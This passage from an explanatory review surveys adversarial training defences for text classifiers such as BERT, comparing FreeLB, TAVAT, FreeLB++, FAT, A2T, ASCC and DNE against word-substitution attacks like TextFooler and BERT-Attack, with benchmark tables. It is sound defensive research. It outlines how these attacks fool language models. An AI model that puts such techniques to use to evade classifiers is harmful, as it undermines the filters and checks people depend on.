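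Dropout can bring the same mismatch back. It switches off a random selection of the network's units in each pass to keep the model from relying too heavily on any of them. If the selection changes between steps, each step computes its gradient on a slightly different network, and a perturbation that raises the loss of one may have little effect on the loss of the next. Zhu and colleagues therefore use the same selection, or dropout mask, for all $K$ steps on a batch.

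The FreeLB paper compares fixed and changing dropout masks on RoBERTa-large, with five runs per setting. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, the median score was 67.6 with ordinary training, 69.3 with FreeLB and changing masks, and 71.1 with FreeLB and a fixed mask. On RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the corresponding scores were 85.6, 87.1 and 88.1. The gain from fixing the mask on RTE is smaller than the spread between runs, so the evidence for a fixed mask is stronger on CoLA.

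FreeLB also made models more stable around the original embeddings. Zhu and colleagues used 2,000 steps of PGD to search for the largest rise in loss near each text's embeddings. On MRPC, a collection of sentence pairs that may be paraphrases, the median rise was 0.0102 after ordinary training, 0.0057 after PGD training and 0.0036 after FreeLB. On CoLA, PGD training made the model about twenty times less stable than ordinary training, while FreeLB made it about four times more stable.

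FreeLB raised BERT's GLUE score on clean data from 78.3 to 79.4. The RTE score rose from 66.4 to 70.1, while the score on the sentiment task barely changed and the MRPC score fell slightly.

Even when the gradients need no extra computation, the additional passes can take too long. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a logical reasoning competition entry that used FreeLB with a smaller model but dropped it when training the larger one. A consistency penalty had achieved the same score without multiplying the training time.

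### TAVAT: a starting point and a limit for each token

Li and Qiu saw two weaknesses in FreeLB. It starts its perturbations from random noise in every batch, although the same tokens recur across texts and may need similar perturbations each time. It also sets one limit on perturbation size for the whole text, although "superb" matters more to a review's sentiment than "has" does.

Token-aware virtual adversarial training (TAVAT) keeps a table with one perturbation for each item in the vocabulary. When a token appears in a batch, its perturbation starts from the stored vector. After $K$ steps, the algorithm writes the result back to the table, so the next batch that contains the token starts from the updated vector.

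For the limits, TAVAT gives each token $i$ its own perturbation $\eta^i$ and scales it by a factor $n^i$:

$$\eta_{t+1}^i = n^i\left(\eta_t^i + \alpha\,\frac{g^i}{\lVert g^i \rVert}\right), \qquad n^i = \frac{\lVert \eta_t^i \rVert}{\max_j \lVert \eta_t^j \rVert}$$

Suppose the current perturbations have lengths of 0.20 for "superb", 0.10 for "acting" and 0.04 for "has". Their factors are 1, 0.5 and 0.2. After the next step, "superb" keeps its full perturbation, while the perturbations of "acting" and "has" shrink to a half and a fifth of their size. The algorithm then projects the perturbation of the whole text back inside the norm bound, as PGD does. It also adds a second, FreeLB-style perturbation without these factors. One backward pass gives the gradients for both perturbations, so TAVAT needs no more passes than FreeLB.

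Li and Qiu wanted to allow larger perturbations for tokens with larger gradients. The published formula does this only indirectly, because it first scales every token's gradient to length 1. It allows a token a larger perturbation when that token's perturbation is already long, which happens when successive gradients point the same way.

The stored perturbations and the token factors each helped when Li and Qiu tested them separately on BERT. The RTE score was 70.0 with neither, 72.5 with the stored perturbations alone, 73.0 with the token factors alone and 74.0 with both. Even without adversarial training, adding the table of stored perturbations to BERT's embeddings before ordinary training raised the RTE score from 63.5 to 72.0. A table learned on the unrelated CoLA task raised it to 70.0. Much of TAVAT's gain may therefore come from better embeddings, and less from learning to resist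 perturbations.

Li and Qiu's GLUE score of 80.9 for TAVAT is probably not on the same scale as FreeLB's 79.4, and their scores on individual tasks suggest a smaller gain on clean data. Those scores put TAVAT 0.4 points ahead of FreeLB, which would make its GLUE score about 79.8. Their table has no result for WNLI, the ninth GLUE task. If TAVAT is given BERT's usual WNLI score of 65.1, its average is 79.7.

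In Li and Qiu's one test against a real attack, TextFooler reduced accuracy on IMDB to 13.6% for ordinary BERT and 15.8% for the model trained with TAVAT. TextFooler had to change 17.3% of the words in the reviews to fool the TAVAT model, compared with 6.1% for ordinary BERT, and needed nearly twice as many queries, but it still succeeded on most reviews. In Wang and Lin's later tests with BERT, neither TAVAT nor FreeLB consistently did better under attack.

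### FreeLB++: no norm bound and more steps

FreeLB and TAVAT keep their perturbations small. Li and colleagues asked whether larger ones would make a better defence. Their variant, FreeLB++, drops FreeLB's projection and takes more steps.

The perturbation still has a limit without the projection. PGD scales the gradient to length 1 before multiplying it by $\alpha$, so every step has length $\alpha$. The sum of two vectors is never longer than their lengths added together, which gives

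$$\lVert \delta_{t+1} \rVert \le \lVert \delta_t \rVert + \alpha$$

Applying this to each of the $K$ steps gives

$$\lVert \delta_K \rVert \le \lVert \delta_0 \rVert + K\alpha$$

The random start $\delta_0$ is usually short, so the perturbation's maximum length is roughly the number of steps times the step size. The perturbation reaches this length only if every step points in the same direction.

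In the toy example, a perturbation that starts at length 0.1 and takes three steps of 0.3 can reach a length of at most 1.0. Without the projection, it reaches 0.87, and the classifier's confidence falls to 57%. A fourth step lowers the confidence to 44% and changes the label. With the norm bound of 0.5, the confidence would stay at or above 72% regardless of the number of steps.

Li and colleagues varied the norm bound on AG News and attacked the resulting BERT models. The table gives accuracy under attack:

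| Norm bound | FreeLB, TextFooler | FreeLB, BERT-Attack | PGD, TextFooler | PGD, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 30.5% | 43.6% | 21.8% | 31.5% |
| 0.1 | 36.1% | 40.0% | 43.6% | 45.1% |
| 1 | 45.8% | 42.5% | 45.2% | 45.3% |
| None | 45.8% | 42.5% | 45.2% | 45.3% |

The last two rows are identical, as the derivation predicts. Once the bound exceeds what the steps can reach, removing it makes no difference.

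A looser bound clearly helped against TextFooler. Against BERT-Attack, it helped PGD but not FreeLB, whose three results are close enough that chance could explain the differences in a sample of 1,000 texts. Clean accuracy stayed between 94.9% and 95.5%.

The comparison with a bound of 0.01 makes FreeLB++ look somewhat better than it should. Li and colleagues cite 0.01 as FreeLB's typical setting, but Zhu and colleagues used it only for WNLI. Their bounds for the other eight GLUE tasks ranged from 0.15 to 0.6. On five of those tasks, the steps alone could not have reached the bound. For MRPC, for example, the bound was 0.4, but three steps of 0.04 add at most 0.12. This supports Li and colleagues' argument that the number and size of the steps deserve as much attention as the bound.

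They then varied the number of steps. Clean accuracy peaked at five steps. Accuracy under attack rose until about 30 steps for FreeLB++ and about 10 for PGD without projection, then fell. With 30 steps on AG News, FreeLB++ kept 51.5% accuracy under TextFooler, the best result in their benchmark, but its 41.8% under BERT-Attack was slightly lower than ordinary FreeLB's. On IMDB, however, FreeLB++ with ten steps kept 39.9% accuracy under BERT-Attack, compared with 21.7% for FreeLB.

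Li and colleagues explain the peak as a balance. With too few steps, training covers too little of the space around each text for the model to withstand a strong attack. With too many, the perturbed embeddings no longer resemble the original text, and training on them damages the model. With a fixed norm bound, more steps search the same region more thoroughly. Without one, they also enlarge the region, so the experiment can't show whether the benefit of 30 steps comes from better searching, longer perturbations or both.

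### FAT: one step and a memory of the last epoch

Results from Yang and colleagues suggest that thorough searching matters less. For 1,000 IMDB reviews, they compared the sign of the perturbation from one step with the sign from several steps at each coordinate of the embeddings. The signs agreed on more than 90% of the coordinates, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Perturbations of the same review in successive epochs also agreed in sign on 77% to 97% of the coordinates.

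Their method, Fast Adversarial Training (FAT), uses both findings. It remembers the perturbation $\delta'$ of each training text from the previous epoch and starts in the same general direction:

$$\delta_0 = \frac{U(0,\epsilon_0)\odot \operatorname{sign}(\delta')}{\sqrt{n d}}$$

Here $U(0,\epsilon_0)$ is a set of random numbers between 0 and $\epsilon_0$, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, $n$ is the number of words and $d$ is the length of each embedding. The signs come from the previous epoch, so only the sizes are random. FAT then takes one step of length 0.2 and trains the model on the result. TAVAT also reuses old perturbations, but it stores one per vocabulary item. FAT keeps the context of each word by storing one per training text.

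FAT needs two backward passes per batch, one for the perturbation and one for the model. Five-step PGD needs six. FAT can therefore train for 30 epochs in the time PGD takes for 10, apart from a small overhead for storing the old perturbations. The table shows the accuracy of BERT under TextFooler on IMDB, AG News and QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question:

| Training | IMDB | AG News | QNLI |
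|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.5% | 20.5% | 5.3% |
| PGD, 10 epochs | 26.3% | 37.2% | 28.1% |
| FAT, 10 epochs | 37.8% | 37.1% | 29.1% |
| FAT with a random start, 30 epochs | 67.3% | 60.8% | 44.8% |
| FAT, 30 epochs | 70.8% | 62.3% | 48.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from longer training. After ten epochs, FAT beat PGD on IMDB but only matched it on the other two datasets. Twenty more epochs added 19 to 33 points. The remembered starting direction added 1.5 to 3.5 points here, but on AG News it slightly lowered accuracy under BERT-Attack and TextBugger. When Yang and colleagues also trained PGD for 30 epochs on IMDB, PGD came close to FAT but took about three times as long.

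Clean accuracy levels off after a few epochs, but resistance to attack keeps improving for much longer. This casts doubt on earlier comparisons in which researchers stopped training every method after ten epochs.

FAT's figures are not comparable with those for FreeLB++, because Yang and colleagues used TextAttack's default settings on 800 texts per collection and did not apply Li and colleagues' four limits. They also took the results for ordinary training and PGD from an earlier paper.

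FAT also helped against GBDA, an attack that uses the model's gradients. GBDA left ordinary BERT with 0.4% accuracy on both IMDB and AG News, and FAT raised this to 46.8% and 26.5%. FAT offered almost no protection against MAYA, which can rephrase whole sentences as well as replace words. Under MAYA, accuracy on IMDB was 8.8% with FAT and 4.3% for ordinary BERT.

### Do perturbed embeddings stand for real text?

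All these methods train models on vectors that probably match no word, which is partly why Miyato and colleagues did not propose theirs as a defence. A model might learn to handle inputs that no attacker can send.

Zhu and colleagues reply that the embedding adversary is "strictly stronger" than one limited to text, because it can make changes that no choice of words could produce. A model that withstands the stronger adversary should also withstand the weaker one.

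This reply works only if the permitted region contains the embeddings of the substitutes an attacker would use. That condition is hard to meet because the norm bound covers the whole text. If an attacker replaces $m$ words and each new embedding lies at distance $d$ from the old one, the total perturbation has length $d\sqrt{m}$. In Li and colleagues' AG News tests, an attacker may change about 13 words per article. Their results were the same with a bound of 1 as with no bound, which suggests that the perturbations stayed shorter than 1. Spread evenly over 13 words, such a perturbation shifts each embedding by at most $1/\sqrt{13}$, or about 0.28. The embedding adversary is stronger than the text attacker only if the substitutes are at least that close. Otherwise it cannot reproduce some of the attacker's substitutions, even though it can make many changes that the attacker cannot.

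The region also contains many vectors that are not the embeddings of real substitutes. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) points out that a model can be vulnerable to perturbed embeddings and still be robust to text attacks, because the vectors that fool it may not correspond to any real words. Training the model to resist those vectors uses up capacity without stopping any attack.

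One early remedy was to steer perturbations towards real words. *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* (2019) describes iAdvT-Text, a method that finds each word's nearest neighbours and allows perturbations only along combinations of the directions towards them. This makes it easier to see which words a perturbation points to. However, the method restricts only their direction, so the perturbed embedding can still stop short of a neighbour or land between several.

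Tests with newer models show that training on perturbed embeddings can protect against attacks on real text, but not reliably. In *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied three-step FreeLB to Llama 3 8B, a generative model from 2024, and attacked it with word substitutions and misspellings. Accuracy under attack rose from 24.5% without a defence to 67.3% on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and from 40.6% to 65.0% on a set of questions about social situations.

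With FreeLB, accuracy under attack on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, fell from 48.0% to 22.1%, even though clean accuracy rose from 68.1% to 74.1%. Accuracy under attack also fell on HotpotQA, from 51.0% to 43.8%, but that comparison is hard to trust because the undefended model scored higher under attack than on clean text. Abouzaid and colleagues attribute FreeLB's inconsistent results to the mismatch between continuous perturbations in training and discrete changes in the attack.

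A more direct comparison comes from *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, which tested models that give texts a score: retrievers and rerankers, which search engines use to find and order passages, and reward models, which rate chatbot answers. The experiment compared one-step PGD on embeddings with two kinds of training on real edits. One used HotFlip's gradient-guided token swaps, and the other used simple random edits such as deleted letters and swapped words. The table shows how many edits a HotFlip attack needed on average, with failed attacks counted as 512:

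| Model | No defence | PGD on embeddings | Simple edits | HotFlip edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 16.2 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 18.4 |
| Reranker | 61.8 | 76.2 | 106 | 178 |
| Reward model | 93.8 | 123 | 176 | 258 |

PGD training made the attack harder in all three cases, so its perturbations had something in common with real token changes. Training on real edits helped more. HotFlip training had the advantage of matching the attack, but training on simple edits, which needs no gradients, also beat PGD on every model. On clean text, however, PGD gave retrievers and rerankers the lowest loss of all the training methods in the experiment.

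## Training on substituted words

Training on texts with real words substituted avoids the main doubt about perturbed embeddings, but it brings back the slow search.

### One-off augmentation and fresh examples

The simplest procedure is adversarial data augmentation:

1. Train a classifier as usual.
2. Run an attack such as TextFooler on its training texts, and keep the altered texts that fool it.
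3. Add these to the training set with their original labels.
4. Train the classifier again on the larger set.

Training on substituted words has little effect on clean accuracy. BERT lost at most 0.2 percentage points in tests by Li and colleagues. But they point out that the developer has to pick an attack in advance, and that the examples it finds cover only a tiny part of the space of possible substitutions. MixADA, an extension of the method, blends training examples to cover more of that space.

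The examples also go out of date, because the attack targeted the first classifier's errors and the retrained classifier makes different ones. The developer should ideally repeat the attack as the model changes. This takes far more computation than one-off augmentation, because the attack has to run in every epoch or even for every batch, instead of once on the training texts.

*Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (2021) compared the two approaches, calling them offline and online augmentation. Online augmentation gave by far the best accuracy under attack but made training 20 to 270 times slower. Offline augmentation did worse than sampling random substitutions, which takes very little compute.

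*Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding* (2020) describes a method that replaces words in each training text with new random synonyms every epoch, which shows the model many variants of the text without enlarging the training set.

Random sampling rarely finds the hardest combinations of substitutions. In *Defense against Synonym Substitution-based Adversarial Attacks via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2021) used random synonyms in training and at test time. On IMDB, an LSTM (an older type of network that reads a text word by word) kept 71.5% accuracy under the greedy attack PWWS but only 35.5% under a genetic attack, which searches more widely. Dong and colleagues found that random augmentation trailed their own search-based method by 46 percentage points on IMDB under a genetic attack. The gap was only 7.8 points on SNLI,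 where the attacker has far fewer possible combinations. Random substitution is therefore a sensible baseline, but a good score against a greedy attack is weak evidence that it will hold up against a better search.

### A2T: a faster attack for training

Yoo and Qi tried to make fresh examples affordable with a method called A2T, short for "Attacking to Training". The model trains on clean and altered texts with equal weight:

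$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(\theta,x,y) + L(\theta,A(\theta,x,y),y)\big]$$

Here $A(\theta,x,y)$ is the altered text that the attack finds for the model with parameters $\theta$.

The attack resembles TextFooler but saves time in two places. Instead of deleting words one at a time, A2T ranks them all with one forward and one backward pass, using the gradient of the loss with respect to each word's embedding $e_i$:

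$$I(x_i) = \lVert \nabla_{e_i} L(\theta,x,y)\rVert_1$$

The score is the sum of the gradient's absolute values. If the model splits a word into several tokens, A2T averages their scores. A2T also replaces the Universal Sentence Encoder with DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT. The Universal Sentence Encoder can use 9 gigabytes of graphics memory, while DistilBERT needs about a tenth as much.

Gradient ranking alone cut the time TextFooler took to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews from 17,268 to 8,760 seconds. The full A2T attack took 5,988 seconds, or about six seconds per review.

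A2T considers up to 20 replacements per word. The standard version takes them from counter-fitted embeddings, the kind TextFooler uses. The A2T-MLM variant takes them from the words BERT predicts would fit in the original word's place. Both versions require each replacement to have the same part of speech as the original word and the sentence similarity to be at least 0.9, and they change at most 10% of the words. The standard version also requires a word similarity of at least 0.8. TextAttack's *Making Vanilla Adversarial Training of NLP Models Feasible!* lists the attack as one of the library's ready-made recipes.

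A2T trains the model for one epoch on clean text, then for three adversarial epochs. Before each adversarial epoch, it attacks the current model until it has new examples equal to 20% of the training set. If an attack fails, it tries another text. During training, each attack may query the model at most 200 times.

This schedule is a compromise between the offline and online approaches, since the examples are new in each epoch but not in each batch. Yoo and Qi chose it partly because the attack's helper networks and the model in training do not fit on the same graphics card. They also found that more examples did not help on IMDB, where a 20% share gave a more robust model than larger shares, up to 100%.

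Yoo and Qi report the speed of the attack but not the total training time. 20% of their 20,000 IMDB training reviews is 4,000 examples per epoch. At six seconds each, generating these would take almost seven hours per epoch if every attack succeeded, or 20 hours over the three adversarial epochs. Failed attacks would increase this time, while the limit of 200 queries and additional graphics cards would reduce it. TextFooler would need about 19 hours per epoch on the same assumptions.

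### What A2T achieved

Yoo and Qi trained BERT and RoBERTa on IMDB, Yelp, SNLI and Rotten Tomatoes, the collection of short film-review snippets also known as Movie Review. The table shows the results for BERT, with ordinary training before the arrow and A2T after it. The first row gives clean accuracy and the others give attack success rates, so lower is better there:

| | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes | Yelp | SNLI |
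|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 94.0 → 94.5% | 85.4 → 85.6% | 96.3 → 96.7% | 90.3 → 90.2% |
| A2T attack | 42.9 → 12.7% | 20.9 → 13.2% | 25.4 → 11.5% | 53.3 → 15.6% |
| TextFooler | 85.0 → 66.0% | 91.6 → 90.6% | 55.9 → 57.9% | 97.5 → 92.2% |
| PWWS | 87.5 → 70.9% | 82.1 → 80.4% | 67.9 → 65.4% | 98.5 → 97.5% |
| BAE | 60.5 → 46.7% | 52.6 → 51.5% | 37.8 → 34.4% | 76.7 → 75.9% |
| SememePSO | 43.8 → 16.5% | 81.6 → 73.2% | 40.3 → 26.4% | 92.1 → 89.1% |

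The training hardly changed clean accuracy and protected well against the attack it used. RoBERTa showed the same pattern, with A2T's success rate falling from 34.3% to 12.4% on IMDB and from 48.4% to 8.3% on SNLI. Additional data of any kind would have produced some of the gain on IMDB. Back-translation, which paraphrases texts by translating them into German and back, reduced A2T's success against BERT from 42.9% to 33.1%, although it did not target the model's weaknesses.

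The results against other attacks are less impressive than Yoo and Qi's summary suggests. They note that training with A2T or A2T-MLM reduced the success of the other four attacks in all but five of 64 cases, but many of the reductions are tiny. On Rotten Tomatoes, TextFooler still fooled the BERT model trained with A2T on nine texts out of ten, and a change of one percentage point in a test of 1,000 texts could easily be chance. Only IMDB shows large gains against all four attacks. Its reviews are long, so the 10% limit lets A2T change more words, and the resulting training examples may be closer to what the other attacks produce.

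The gains against SememePSO on IMDB and Yelp also call for some caution. SememePSO can need far more than the 5,000 queries that Yoo and Qi allowed, so a model that only slowed the search would also do well.

Another of their experiments shows why old adversarial examples are a poor test of a new model's robustness. They collected 1,000 IMDB texts with which TextFooler had fooled ordinary BERT. The model trained with A2T labelled 94% of them correctly, but TextFooler still succeeded 66% of the time when it attacked that model directly. On Rotten Tomatoes, the A2T model labelled 58% of the old examples correctly, but a new attack succeeded 91% of the time. One-off augmentation has the same weakness, because it trains a model on errors found in its predecessor.

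The source of the replacement words also matters. A2T-MLM reduced BERT's clean accuracy on all four collections, with the largest drop on SNLI, from 90.3% to 87.9%. It also raised TextFooler's success rate against the Yelp model from 55.9% to 67.7%. Yoo and Qi suspect that BERT's suggestions often change the meaning of the text, as the human tests of BAE also indicate. If so, training teaches the model to keep the original label for some texts whose correct label has changed.

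Besides improving robustness, A2T raised accuracy on texts from a different source in six of eight cases, although BERT trained on Rotten Tomatoes lost about two points on Yelp. It also made explanations of BERT's predictions more faithful on the three review collections, meaning that deleting the words identified as important in an explanation lowered the model's confidence more.

### ASCC: searching the convex hull

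A2T still tests substitutions one by one. Dong and colleagues instead search the convex hull of each word's synonyms, where they can follow the gradient. Their method, ASCC (adversarial sparse convex combination), represents every point in the hull as a weighted average of the embeddings $v_j$ of the word and its synonyms:

$$\hat v = \sum_j w_j v_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{u_j}}{\sum_k e^{u_k}}$$

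The numbers $u_j$ can take any value. The formula turns them into positive weights that add up to 1, so the search stays inside the hull without projection.

The hull is much smaller than a box or ball around the same synonyms. When Dong and colleagues projected the embeddings onto two dimensions, the average hull covered 29% of the area of the smallest box and 8% of the area of the smallest ball.

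Most points in the hull are still not words, however. ASCC therefore subtracts a penalty from the loss that the search tries to raise:

$$\max_u\; L(\hat v) - \lambda H(w), \qquad H(w) = -\sum_j w_j \ln w_j$$

$H$ is the entropy of the weights. It is zero when one word has all the weight and highest when all words share it equally. ASCC averages the entropy over the words in a text. The factor $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

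Here is an invented example with the word "superb" and three synonyms. Each word has a two-dimensional embedding, and the correct label is positive. The classifier's confidence in that label is $1/(1+e^{-s})$ with $s = (x_1-2)^2 + (x_2-2)^2 - 1$, so it is lowest at the point (2, 2). The penalty factor is 2:

| Weights | Point | Confidence in "positive" | Loss | Entropy | Loss − 2 × entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
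| All on "superb" | (4, 2) | 95% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| All on "wonderful" | (1, 4) | 98% | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| All on "magnificent" | (0, 1) | 98% | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| All on "super" | (3, 1) | 73% | 0.31 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Half "super", half "wonderful" | (2, 2.5) | 32% | 1.14 | 0.69 | −0.25 |
| A quarter on each word | (2, 2) | 27% | 1.31 | 1.39 | −1.46 |

The classifier classifies all four words correctly but fails at the equal mixture, which no attacker can type. A search without the penalty moves toward that mixture because it has the highest loss, and training then corrects an error that would never occur. With the penalty, "super" scores highest, and it is also the best substitute available to a real attacker.

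The result depends on the strength of the penalty. With a factor of 1, a mixture of about two-thirds "super" and one-third "wonderful" would score 0.60, higher than any single word.

Dong and colleagues found that the penalty also helps in practice. For a convolutional network (CNN) on IMDB, raising the factor from 0 to 10 increased accuracy under PWWS from 61.6% to 75.7% and under a genetic attack from 75.1% to 78.2%. Clean accuracy rose from 80.6% to 82.2%. With a factor of 15, accuracy fell on clean text and under the genetic attack but continued to rise under PWWS, to 78.3%. Dong and colleagues explain the decline by arguing that a very strong penalty pushes the search so far toward sparse weights that it misses the damaging perturbations.

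In full training, ASCC takes ten search steps per batch to look for the mixtures that move the model's prediction furthest from its prediction on the clean text. The model then learns to keep the two predictions close and to label the clean text correctly. On one older graphics card, training small networks took 1.5 to 2 hours on IMDB and 12 to 15 hours on SNLI.

On IMDB, ASCC raised BERT's accuracy under a genetic attack from 16.4% to 70.2%, but clean accuracy fell from 92.2% to 77.5%. The attack used the same synonym sets as the defence, and ASCC does worse when the two sets differ.

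Much of the protection seems to come from the embeddings. Each mixture passes gradients back to all the synonyms it contains, so training adjusts their embeddings together. Dong and colleagues froze the embeddings from an ASCC model and trained a new LSTM on them normally. Its accuracy under the genetic attack was 73.4%, compared with 7.9% for an LSTM with standard embeddings, though its clean accuracy was 84.1% instead of 88.5%. A CNN using the same frozen embeddings had 71.9% accuracy under attack, so the benefit is not limited to LSTMs.

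### DNE: sampling the convex hull

Zhou and colleagues' Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble (DNE) starts from random mixtures. It draws the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces sets of positive numbers that add up to 1. A parameter $\alpha$ controls how evenly the weights are spread. According to the 2020 preprint, *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, nearly all the weight goes to one word as $\alpha$ approaches zero, and every draw approaches the plain average as $\alpha$ grows without limit. In the example above, that average would be (2, 2).

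DNE takes three gradient steps towards higher loss from each random mixture and trains on the points along the way, much as FreeLB does. Dong and colleagues object that these steps can make a sparse starting mixture less sparse. In the example, a mixture close to "super" would drift towards the middle of the hull, because nothing keeps it near a word.

DNE also covers more words than ASCC. When the model is in use, DNE mixes each word it receives with that word's synonyms. If an attacker has replaced "superb" with "super", the mixture may include words that are not synonyms of "superb". Zhou and colleagues therefore extend the hull during training to include synonyms of synonyms, with smaller weights. For each input, DNE draws several mixtures, 16 in their main tests, and combines the predictions.

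Zhou and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time from a CNN on IMDB to see which mattered. The full method had 86.2% clean accuracy and 75.4% accuracy under a genetic attack. Accuracy under attack fell by 45 points without the synonyms of synonyms and by 34.6 without the gradient steps. It fell by 12.8 points when they updated only the original word's embedding, and by 9.4 when they used one prediction instead of 16. None of these changes lowered clean accuracy by more than half a point, and removing the gradient steps raised it by 1.6 points.

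They also tested whether mixtures are necessary. When each search started from a randomly chosen real word, accuracy under the genetic attack was 54.6%. Starting from mixtures with evenly distributed random weights raised it to 78.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 85% to 82.4%. Vectors that match no word can therefore be useful in training. This fits ASCC's results, where a moderate penalty on mixtures worked better overall than no penalty or a very strong one.

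On IMDB, DNE raised an LSTM's accuracy under the genetic attack from 0.2% to 82.8% and lowered its clean accuracy from 89.6% to 87.5%. On SNLI, it raised BERT's accuracy under the same attack from 19.9% to 62.7% with almost no loss of accuracy on clean text. As in the ASCC tests, the attacker used the defender's synonym sets.

### Choosing between words and embeddings

A developer with little computing power will usually do best with perturbed embeddings. FAT and three-step FreeLB need two or three backward passes per batch, while ASCC needs eleven: ten for the search and one for the model. DNE's training search is short, but the trained model makes 16 predictions per text, so it needs more computation every time someone uses it. The other methods add no computation after training. Fresh word substitutions take the longest to produce, but they can make a model more robust. In *Achieving Model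 Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, FreeLB took little computation and improved robustness, but training on searched substitutions improved it far more.

Perturbing embeddings also requires no synonym set, which helps with specialised vocabulary or languages that lack good synonym lists. ASCC and DNE both require one. Standard A2T needs embeddings that separate synonyms from antonyms. A2T-MLM does not, but its substitutes often change the meaning.

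The effect on clean accuracy also favours perturbed embeddings. Li and colleagues trained BERT with most of these methods under the same conditions:

| Training | Clean accuracy, AG News | Clean accuracy, IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5% | 92.1% |
| One-off augmentation | 94.4% | 91.9% |
| ASCC | 92.3% | 87.8% |
| DNE | 93.9% | 90.4% |
| PGD on embeddings | 94.7% | 93.2% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 93.0% |

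ASCC's 4.3-point drop in clean accuracy on IMDB is much smaller than the 14.7 points in its original paper, so the drop depends heavily on the settings. It also depends on the model. Nguyen and Luu (2022), in *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, tested BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on three datasets. ASCC lowered clean accuracy in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by 0.6 to 3.8 points. DNE lowered it by up to 2.2 points with BERT, but barely changed it or raised it slightly with RoBERTa and XLNet.

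Word-based training makes the most sense when the developer knows which substitutions to expect and has enough compute for the search. Spam filtering is one example when the same disguised words keep appearing, because the developer can collect the substitutes from real messages.

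## What the benchmarks found

Two benchmarks have compared adversarial training with other defences under the same conditions, and their results seem to conflict. In 2021 Li and colleagues concluded that adversarial training methods "are still the most effective defenders". In 2025 Wang and Lin found that perturbing embeddings usually added only a few points of accuracy under attack and made training several times slower. Part of the conflict arises because Wang and Lin did not test FreeLB++, the method that did best in the 2021 benchmark.

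### The 2021 benchmark

Li and colleagues trained BERT with eleven defences on AG News and IMDB. They measured clean accuracy on the full test sets, then attacked 1,000 randomly chosen texts from each collection with TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack, using the same four limits throughout.

The defenders also had no access to the attackers' synonym sets. Attackers took synonyms from counter-fitted embeddings, while defences that needed a synonym set took theirs from GloVe, an older collection of word vectors. Even so, about 70% of the words in the defenders' lists had an entry in the attackers' lists, and for those words the attackers' lists contained 73% of the defenders' synonyms.

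Two of the rival defences, SAFER and RanMASK, use randomised smoothing. They make many randomly altered copies of each input, classify every copy and combine the results, so that a few adversarial words have less influence. SAFER replaces words with random synonyms, while RanMASK replaces random words with a mask token. Both can also certify some inputs, which means proving that no substitution of a given kind would change the label. Only SAFER's proof requires the defender to know the attacker's synonyms. Li and colleagues averaged the scores of 100 copies per text on AG News and 16 on IMDB, because combining the copies' labels by vote can make an ensemble look more robust than it is.

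The results on AG News, in percent, were:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 19.1 | 23.5 | 27.2 |
| One-off augmentation | 94.4 | 38.6 | 43.3 | 42.9 |
| PGD | 94.7 | 24.8 | 26.7 | 39.4 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 32.9 | 43.9 |
| TAVAT | 94.8 | 31.0 | 34.2 | 45.0 |
| ASCC | 92.3 | 28.2 | 37.0 | 32.7 |
| DNE | 93.9 | 28.7 | 28.2 | 42.4 |
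| SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 41.2 | 39.3 |
| RanMASK | 91.7 | 37.9 | 45.0 | **49.5** |
| FreeLB++ | **95.1** | **51.5** | **55.9** | 41.8 |

FreeLB++ led by almost 13 points under TextFooler and 11 under TextBugger. Under BERT-Attack it came seventh of the eleven defences, nearly eight points behind RanMASK. TextFooler and TextBugger take replacements from the same word embeddings, whereas BERT-Attack uses a language model to predict which words would fit, so FreeLB++'s two wins are only partly independent evidence of its robustness. Large perturbations may resemble swaps between nearby synonyms more closely than they resemble BERT's suggestions, though Li and colleagues did not test this.

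RanMASK's protection on AG News lowered clean accuracy by 2.8 points because it hid 90% of the words in each copy of a text. It also required running the model 100 times for every text.

The ranking also depends on how carefully Li and colleagues tuned each method. They chose the number of steps for FreeLB++ by trying several values, but took most other settings from the original papers. PGD did much better in their separate test without a norm bound, and those scores would have ranked it second against both TextFooler and BERT-Attack.

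On IMDB, FreeLB++ came first under all three attacks:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| One-off augmentation | 91.9 | 19.0 | 16.1 | 7.4 |
| PGD | **93.2** | 26.0 | 18.9 | 21.0 |
| FreeLB | 93.0 | 29.4 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| TAVAT | 93.0 | 28.2 | 22.8 | 19.2 |
| ASCC | 87.8 | 19.4 | 14.1 | 11.0 |
| DNE | 90.4 | 28.0 | 26.5 | 27.0 |
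| SAFER | 91.5 | 39.5 | 40.0 | 38.5 |
| RanMASK | 92.3 | 22.0 | 18.0 | 36.0 |
| FreeLB++ | **93.2** | **45.3** | **42.9** | **39.9** |

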